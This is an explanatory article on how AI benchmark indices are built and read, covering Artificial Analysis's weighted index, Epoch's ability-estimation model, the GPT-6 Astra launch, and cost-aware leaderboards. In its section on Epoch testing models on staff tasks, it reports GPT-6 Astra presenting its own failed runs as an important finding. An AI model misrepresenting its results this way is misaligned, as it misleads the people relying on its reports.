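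The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average, which uses scores and not just rankings. Adding a weak model C doesn't change the averages of A and B. AA-Briefcase is a partial exception because its Elo ratings come from comparisons between models, but Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. However, a weighted average requires the index-maker to decide how many points on a physics test are worth one point on a coding test, and there is no natural ratio.

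Zhang and Hardt call a benchmark diverse if its tasks rank the models differently, and stable if its overall ranking stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter. One such change is shrinking the gaps between models on a single task while keeping their order. In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, they found that the more diverse benchmarks were less stable.

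If every test ranks the models in the same order, a weighted average with any positive weights gives that order too, but one test would have been enough. Tests that disagree add information about what each model is good at, but they also make the top rank depend more on the weights. Version 5 is fairly diverse by this standard. Opus 5.5 leads three of its nine tests, and five other models lead the remaining six.

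Models with very different totals usually keep their order when the weights change. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, has a total of 46, which is 12 points below Opus. It scores 37% on HLE-Diamond, 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 45% on the physics test and, like every other open model, at most 28% on FrontierCode. Opus is at least 16 points ahead on all four, so no choice of weights for these tests could put Kimi ahead of Opus. Kimi does have the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, so a buyer who cares almost entirely about command-line work might prefer it.

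### Claude Fable 5 at 64.9, 60 and 62

Each revision of the index changes the tests and often their weights, so it shows how much the ranking depends on them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 64.9 points. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1 on 16 June, the model's score was 60.

The revision caused the drop. Both scores are for Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and other models' scores fell in the same week. The older scores for those models come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the 7 June ranking.

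| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 7.5 |

Artificial Analysis replaced three tests with harder versions, dropped the saturated IFBench test, and gave more weight to tests of agents. Fable 5's rating on the largest component, the office-work test GDPval-AA, went from 1932 to 1818 because the new version used a different scale.

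The revision lowered scores by 5 to 12 points depending on the model, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The top three models kept their order. Further down, DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 2.3 points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to 2 points ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 3 points behind GPT-5.5 to 9 points behind.

Fable 5's score then rose without any change to the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to better grading models and updated one of the tests, which raised scores slightly. By 1 September, Fable 5's score was 62.

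Version 5 had a bigger effect on the much-discussed gap between open models and the leader. The best open model was 3 points behind in version 4.3 and 12 behind in version 5. Part of the increase comes from version 5 spreading scores further apart. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 to 29. But doubling a 3-point gap gives only 6, so the new tests also seem to measure things that open models are worse at. The difference is largest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both new to the index. Readers therefore need the scores on individual tests, as well as the overall gap, to judge how far behind open models are.

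Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026, four of them in September alone. A score is of little use without its version number, and a chart that combines scores from different versions can show progress or decline that never happened. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September, while Opus 5.5 led with 58 in October, because the index had changed and not because the best models had become worse. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. Epoch AI avoids the problem by statistically estimating each model's ability from whatever results exist.

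### Who pays for the index

Artificial Analysis earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis (2025) offered AI labs and other businesses subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, and listed benchmarking support among its services. The company tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before their release, and in November 2026 it launched a new benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng is one of its outside investors, as his company DeepLearning.AI disclosed in the article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

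These ties are a reason for caution, but the company's choices don't look like favours to developers. In January 2026 it removed AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, which VentureBeat describes as tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In September it also removed GPQA Diamond. These were the four most popular benchmarks in the announcements of 2025. The company publishes the weight it gives each test, so anyone with the component scores can recalculate the total. Outsiders can also rerun the public tests, but they can't fully check the private 60%, because those questions are withheld to keep them out of training data.

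Developers have begun to include Artificial Analysis's tests in their own launches. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 includes AA-Briefcase, and OpenAI cited Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis also runs, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers regain some of the freedom that the index removes, because they can report the components they like and leave out the rest. Anthropic's table has results for four of the index's nine tests. It also leaves out Sonnet 5.5, whose October rating of 1812 on AA-Briefcase is higher than the 1785 listed for the more expensive Fable 5.2.

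## How the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates ability from incomplete results

The Artificial Analysis index needs a score from every model on every test, and its totals can't be compared across versions. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by estimating each model's underlying ability from whatever scores exist. It can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, including models released years apart.

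*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the paper, and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### Ability, difficulty and steepness

The method resembles item response theory, which was first used for human exams. Raw marks are a poor way to compare two candidates who sat different versions of an exam, because one version may have been harder. Item response theory estimates how able the candidates are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Epoch's version has AI models in place of candidates and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

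expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The same model can therefore have very different scores on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index value of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. In the formula, this gap comes only from differences between the benchmarks.

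Solving for C gives the ability that a single score s implies:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

Suppose model A scores 62% on a benchmark of difficulty 155, and model B scores 80% on one of difficulty 140. Both benchmarks have a steepness of 0.1.

| | Score | Difficulty | Implied ability | Expected score on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 155 | 155 + 4.9 ≈ 160 | 88% |
| Model B | 80% | 140 | 140 + 13.9 ≈ 154 | 47% |

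Model A has the lower score but is the abler model by 6 points.

Steepness depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. To go from 10% to 90%, a model has to gain 44 points on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, but only 22 on one with a steepness of 0.2. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the top score would take about three years to rise from 10% to 90% on the first benchmark and about a year and a half on the second.

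The curve is a simplification because it runs from 0% to 100%. Guessing keeps scores on multiple-choice tests well above 0%, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

### Fitting all the numbers together

Nobody knows the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses in advance, so a program has to estimate them all from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the 6,802 that a complete table would have. From these they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty and a steepness for each benchmark, 255 numbers in total.

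The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1. It uses the formula to predict each of the 1,324 known scores, squares the differences between predicted and actual scores, and adds up the squares. Then it repeatedly adjusts the estimates to reduce this sum until it can't improve the fit. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from growing without limit, which could happen with a benchmark on which every model scored zero. The calculation takes a few seconds.

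Models with scores on more than one benchmark make the benchmarks comparable. Suppose every benchmark's steepness is 0.1, and model X scores 50% on benchmark P and 27% on benchmark Q. Then Q is 10 points harder than P. Model Y scores 50% on Q and 27% on R, so R is 10 points harder than Q. If model Z's only score is 50% on R, its ability is 20 points above X's, although X and Z have no benchmark in common.

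Errors add up along a chain like this. The actual fit uses many overlapping chains, and Epoch AI gives an index value only to models with results on at least four benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, whereas in Epoch's index a score has the most influence where the curve is steep, because a small change in ability there changes the expected score a lot. If two benchmarks have the same steepness, a score of 50% on one influences the ability estimate about 28 times as much as a score of 95% on the other. A saturated benchmark therefore has little effect on the estimates for leading models, but it still helps to place weaker ones.

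Epoch still chooses which benchmarks to include. It looks for a diverse set of benchmarks that are economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it had included 41 by June 2026. If it added ten mathematics tests, the ability estimates would reflect mathematical ability more.

Most models score near zero on very new benchmarks. The curve is flat there, so these scores provide little information for the fit. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

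### Fixing the scale with two models

The scores can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference C − D matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the steepnesses also leaves them unchanged.

In the paper, the researchers set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. For the published index, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale sets freezing water to 0 and boiling water to 100. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals 20/0.84 ≈ 23.8 index points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51 in the paper, converts to 130 + 23.8 × 0.70 ≈ 146.7, close to its September 2026 value of 147.1.

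A value of 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other values. Epoch intends a 10-point gap to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and the formula matches that intention because, with a steepness of 0.1, ten extra points always multiply the odds of success by 2.7.

That regularity comes from the formula, not the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Fitting a differently shaped curve could produce much the same ranking with different gaps between models. So the index is better evidence that one model is ahead of another than that progress has sped up or slowed down.

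### How precise the estimates are

Ho and colleagues tested how firmly the data determine a model's ability by moving the estimate away from its best value until the fitting error rose by 5%. The error bar is the distance moved. Because the 5% threshold is a convention, the bars show which estimates are firmer than others, but not the probability that the true value lies inside them.

The published index has 90% intervals. These are some of the values from Epoch AI's September 2026 table:

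| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5 (anchor) | 150.0 | — |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 128.5 to 135.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (anchor) | 130.0 | — |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |

The anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes their values. Intervals tend to be wider far from the anchors, and LLaMA-7B's spans almost 18 points. The intervals of the top three overlap so much that their order is uncertain. (Some of the error is probably common to all three, such as how far the whole group lies above GPT-5, and that part cancels when a reader compares them with each other.)

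Each new result also changes the fit for every model, so a model's value can shift even when it has no new results of its own. Meta's Muse Spark led Gemini 3 Pro by 154.6 to 153.4 in Epoch AI's August table, but trailed it by 152.6 to 153.1 in September. Values are therefore comparable only if they come from the same date.

The index also gives each model one value, regardless of reasoning effort. The August table lists GPT-5.5 at 158.6 for both the low and Xhigh settings, so the index doesn't help a buyer decide how much effort to pay for.

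### When developers publish only good results

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with a consistent setup. It takes other scores from leaderboards, many of them run by the benchmarks' makers. It also takes scores from developers' model cards and technical reports for a set of older benchmarks, which it added to cover a wider range of difficulty. The outside scores generally come from harnesses that differ between models. Epoch leaves out Elo ratings because the formula needs a score between 0 and 1.

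The fit ignores missing scores. This doesn't bias the estimate if a score is missing for reasons unrelated to how the model did. But a developer can raise its model's estimated ability by leaving out benchmarks on which the model does worse than its general ability would predict. Skipping a benchmark just because it is hard doesn't help, since the formula already accounts for difficulty.

Suppose a model has a true ability of 150 and is tested on eight benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. The formula predicts a score of 50% on each, but the model scores 60% on four and 40% on the other four. With all eight results, the average is 50% and the estimate is correct. If the developer publishes only the four higher scores, the estimate rises to 154. The four-point increase equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

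Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To counter this, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores regardless of the outcome. If outsiders added two of the four bad results in the example, the average would be 53.3% and the estimate would fall to 151.3, which would remove about two thirds of the error.

If all developers were equally selective, much of the remaining error would cancel out. Published scores on a benchmark would be too high for everyone, and the benchmark's estimated difficulty would be too low. Comparisons between models become less accurate when some developers are more selective than others, or when outsiders test some models more thoroughly. Epoch AI prioritizes leading models and has less complete results for smaller ones, so the estimates for small models may depend more on what their developers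 chose to publish.

Independent testing can't correct for a developer that has optimized its model for particular benchmarks, because the score will be high whoever runs the test. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the index understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models' standing dropped when Artificial Analysis switched to newer tests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

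### Is there one ability to measure?

The main objection to the index is that it gives each model a single ability. A model can be excellent at coding and poor at reading images, and the formula can't represent that. Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption is false, but they chose it to see whether the simplest version would give useful results.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch cites this agreement as its reason for building an index around one ability. Some pairs may have as few as five models in common, though, so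 individual correlations could be far off.

The fit also predicts scores fairly well. On average, a model's estimated ability and the benchmark's two numbers account for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

Ho and colleagues also put the index to a tougher test by using it to predict a result from outside the benchmarks. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath did better than the index,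 at 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR time horizon.

All this evidence comes from models of very different strength, which makes a single ability seem to explain scores better than it would among close rivals. A 2026 model will outscore a 2023 model on any benchmark. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent benchmark-specific ability, and the correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Among models that vary half as much in general ability but just as much in benchmark-specific ability, the correlation falls to about 0.40. With a quarter of the original spread in general ability, it falls to 0.14. A single number may therefore work well for comparing models released a year or two apart but poorly for choosing between this month's leaders.

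The errors in the fit show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image benchmark, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google more for images.

Epoch partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. A model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch would expect from a model with 160 overall. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

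These indices help buyers who know what they will use the model for, though most office work doesn't belong to any of the three fields. Each index again assumes a single ability within its field, and Epoch will calculate one from as few as two benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, urge caution with the cybersecurity values for this reason.

### Testing the leaders on Epoch's own work

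A high index value shows that a model does better than others on benchmarks, but not that it can do a job. Epoch has separately tested whether models can do jobs, using the work of its own staff.

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the index paper's first author, made a small first attempt to hand over his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data it was given. The article looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. He estimated a 5% chance that an AI would manage this task by the end of 2026.

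In October, Epoch ran a larger test with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

People graded the results by hand, according to Epoch AI's page on Kelly Hong, the researcher who led the work. They used lists of criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a model's score was the share of criteria it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65%.

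That doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

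The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also the easiest work for benchmarks to grade. They did worse on tasks that required judgement. Open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong published new results on 17 November for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Again, none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. This doesn't contradict their index values, because the index compares models with each other and has no point that marks human-level work.

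The test covers only one research organisation, and its 11 tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores. The staff were also judging whether software could do their own jobs, which might have made them strict. But they accepted automation where it worked. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch also removed the chart task from the test, which keeps the test difficult. But if Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the finding that no model meets the standard partly reflects which tasks remain.

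## How GPT-6 Astra ranked in its launch and in two indices

The two indices can rank the same model differently. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Artificial Analysis tested it the same day and placed it level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra first.

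| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | 162 |

### The launch results

OpenAI's opening paragraphs highlight three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest part of FrontierMath), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also put charts for five benchmarks near the top of the page, including two of these three. These are the scores for all six headline benchmarks as of 5 September, in percent.

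| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 83.0 | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9 | — | 30.2 | — | 7.8 | — |
| ExploitBench | 100.0 | — | 70 | — | 78.5 | — |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6 | 52.6 | 30.0 | 21.4 | 22.4 | — |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 19.1 |
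| AutomationBench | 41.4 | 31.4 | 26.9 | 17.4 | 18.1 | — |

The full announcement has 40 rows of results, 13 of which include no model from another developer. OpenAI says some of these gaps are there because the Fable models refuse most questions on three biology and medicine tests. Astra leads 21 of the other 27 rows, ties one and loses five. It beats Fable 5.1 in 15 of the 17 rows where both have scores.

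Astra won almost every direct comparison with Fable 5.1 that OpenAI chose to show. Its two losses were on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, by 57.2% to 65.0%, and on the Artificial Analysis index, by 4.5 points. The index is an average of tests that OpenAI didn't choose, though OpenAI included the result as the last row of its table on professional work.

### The mix of tests

Most of the disagreement between the indices seems to come from which tests they contain. Astra is unusually good at mathematics, with a record score of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, four points above its general score. In software engineering, it scores 164, three points below Fable 5.1.

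Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these narrower indices keep each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general fit and re-estimate the models' abilities from the scores in one field. The same method puts Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 across all the benchmarks and three points behind it on software alone. Anthropic's models showed this pattern before Astra existed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found it in most generations of Claude, although the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

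The September versions of Artificial Analysis's index had no dedicated mathematics test, so mathematics, Astra's best subject, counted only indirectly, through tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 6 points more than Sol. Overall, Astra's gains and losses against Sol roughly cancelled out. It scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on the long business projects of AA-Briefcase but about 80 lower on the office tasks of GDPval-AA. It also scored two or three points lower on tests of customer support, scientific programming and long documents.

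The two organisations agree on coding. Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index, for which it runs models in coding apps such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Fable 5.1 scored 70 on this index and Astra scored 67.

Within days, Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index, which came close to an experiment on how test selection affects rankings. In the new version, 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, and Sol scored 47. Fable's 4.5-point lead over Astra had disappeared, and Astra's lead over Sol had grown from almost nothing to 6 points.

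Version 4.3 introduced Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a weight of 10%, and a form of AutomationBench, with a weight of 5%. Both were among OpenAI's headline benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points and Sol by 19.2, which accounts for 0.7 and 1.9 points on the index. The rest of the shift must come from AutomationBench, the tests these two replaced, and the changes in version 4.2, which came out the day after the launch. Artificial Analysis had already planned the new tests for version 5, so it doesn't appear to have added them to favour OpenAI.

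The new tests also confirm some of OpenAI's numbers. Artificial Analysis found that Astra fully completed 41.6% of the AutomationBench tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%, both within a point of OpenAI's figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured a larger lead for Astra over Fable than OpenAI had reported. The launch table made Astra look further ahead than it was overall, but not because these scores were wrong.

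### Saturated tests

A near-perfect score can show that a model is very good, but not how far ahead it is. The FrontierMath scores in OpenAI's table are all consistent with a test of 41 problems, with Astra solving 40 and Fable 5.1 solving 36. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable did, plus four more. If two equally good models differed on four problems, one of them would solve all four 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 of the time, so Astra's lead could easily be luck.

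Epoch's formula also shows the difficulty. On a 41-problem test with a steepness of 0.1, going from 20 to 21 correct answers raises a model's implied ability by about 1 point, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by about 7 points (ln(40/1) − ln(39/2) ≈ 0.72, divided by 0.1). A perfect score puts no upper limit on implied ability.

Epoch AI's record value for mathematics must depend on at least two other benchmarks, though. Epoch AI calculates a value for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks, and Astra's 97.6% is outside that range.

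ExploitBench has the same ceiling and a possible contamination problem. Because its software flaws are old enough to have appeared in training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol, its predecessor, scored 5.5%. OpenAI says a limit on the number of steps held Sol back. With fewer restrictions, Sol reached 11.5%, still far behind Astra. OpenAI showed no rival's score on the new version. It also ran these tests without the safeguards in the version of Astra on sale, which refuses to write exploits.

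### Harnesses and reasoning effort

The ARC-AGI-3 row compares results from two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features of OpenAI's API to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

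| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage missed this. Going from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large improvement.

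Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two harness features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings are closer to real use, which is a good reason to prefer the adapter, but then Sol should have been tested with it too. Rival models may also score higher with a better harness. Strands Agents, which was promoting its own harness, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the leaderboard.

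Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, notes that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The published score is 99.9%. The difference probably comes from the effort setting, since 98.6% matches ARC Prize's run at maximum effort and 99.9% matches its run at high effort. The change follows OpenAI's stated rule of reporting the best score at any effort, but the best of six runs will tend to include some luck.

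Neither factor explains why Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below Fable 5.1. Its index doesn't include ARC-AGI-3, and it ran both models at maximum effort. On version 4.3 of the index, the two models scored within a point of each other at each of five effort settings, from 46 and 47 at low effort to 53 each at maximum. Harnesses are harder to rule out as a cause of Epoch's ranking, because some of the scores in its index come from outside tests with different setups.

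### Sampling error

Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 2 points on Epoch's index, which is small enough to be noise. Epoch's data from 1 September don't yet include either model, but the 90% intervals for the leading models in that data are about 6 points wide (Sol's runs from 158.7 to 164.4). An interval that wide implies a standard error of about 3/1.645 ≈ 1.8 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.6 points if their errors are independent. A 2-point lead would be statistically significant only if most of the error were common to both models, because shared error cancels in the difference.

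Chance could have produced Epoch's order, but it probably doesn't explain Fable 5.1's 4.5-point lead on the Artificial Analysis index. A lead of roughly 3 points would be significant on version 5 of that index, and if version 4.1.1 was about as precise, Fable really was better on that set of tests.

Astra's value of 166 is also close to what past progress would predict. Epoch AI fits a straight line to record-setting models, and the line reaches 165.3 on Astra's launch day, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI promised "a new generation of intelligence" in its title, but on this index Astra continues a steady trend. ARC Prize saw a noticeable jump in ability, though it was judging from one benchmark and said it was not claiming Astra was artificial general intelligence.

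OpenAI also blamed noise when its launch numbers kept changing. On the afternoon of the launch, Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78%. It was 83% the next day and back at 87.8% the day after. Astra's score stayed the same, so its lead on the 41-problem test went from four problems to eight, then to six and back to four. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test also changed, from 4.2% to 2% and back.

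An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. That is true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one figure with another. Some of the changes helped rivals, with two Claude models gaining between one and two points on a health benchmark.

### Which claims hold up

| OpenAI's claim | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |
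|---|---|---|
| Most intelligent model | No at launch; tied for first within days | Yes, but within the margin of error |
| Best model for software engineering | No (67 against 70) | No (164 against 167) |
| New records in mathematics | No separate measure | Yes (170) |
| State of the art in professional work | Mixed | No separate measure |
| Most aligned model | No measure | No measure |

The software claim is the weakest, and OpenAI's own coding table only partly supports it. Astra comes first in three of the six rows. Fable 5 is slightly ahead of it on both versions of FrontierCode, and Opus 5 is ahead on the Coding Agent Index. OpenAI left that index's cell blank for Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis had in first place.

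A careful reader could have found most of this on launch day. The Artificial Analysis result was in the announcement, and a footnote mentioned the special harness for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published both of its scores that day, and Willison noted them in his write-up of the launch. But the reader couldn't have known that Artificial Analysis would soon change its tests and move Astra up to a tie.

EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI itself created. The omission was easy to miss, but Artificial Analysis adapted the same dataset for GDPval-AA, where Astra scored about 80 Elo points below Sol. With that gap, graders would prefer Sol's work about 61% of the time. OpenAI may have had a reason other than a weak result for leaving GDPval out, but a buyer who wanted a model for office work would have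 needed to see that result.

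## How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard finds efficient models with a convex hull

GPT-6 Astra's place in both indices depended only on its scores. But buyers also pay for each task, and a model that ranks slightly lower may cost a tenth as much. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which plots each agent's accuracy against its cost and draws a convex hull around the results to find the efficient agents.

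### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and Arvind Narayanan, three of the researchers behind HAL, argued on the blog AI Snake Oil in April 2024 that rankings without costs were no longer useful. Their evidence was an experiment on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) describes the experiment in full.

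Elaborate agents held top places on HumanEval at the time. They ran the model's code on the example tests that come with each problem. If the code failed, they debugged it, searched through alternatives, or had the model reflect on its mistake. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of these agents (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) and compared them with much simpler strategies:

- **Retry** asks the same model again, up to five times in all, until its code passes the example tests.
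- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's answers more random.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only when the code fails the example tests. GPT-4 comes last.

The results are averages of five runs, and the costs cover all 164 problems.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
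| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The highest-scoring elaborate agent beat warming by 0.1 points, which is less than one problem, and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored 5 points lower. It also scored lower than a single attempt by GPT-4, which cost one-seventieth as much as LATS.

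Ranking by accuracy alone encourages this kind of spending, because retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, an earlier programming system whose accuracy rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. They conclude that even researchers who don't care about cost have to control for it, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or just more spending.

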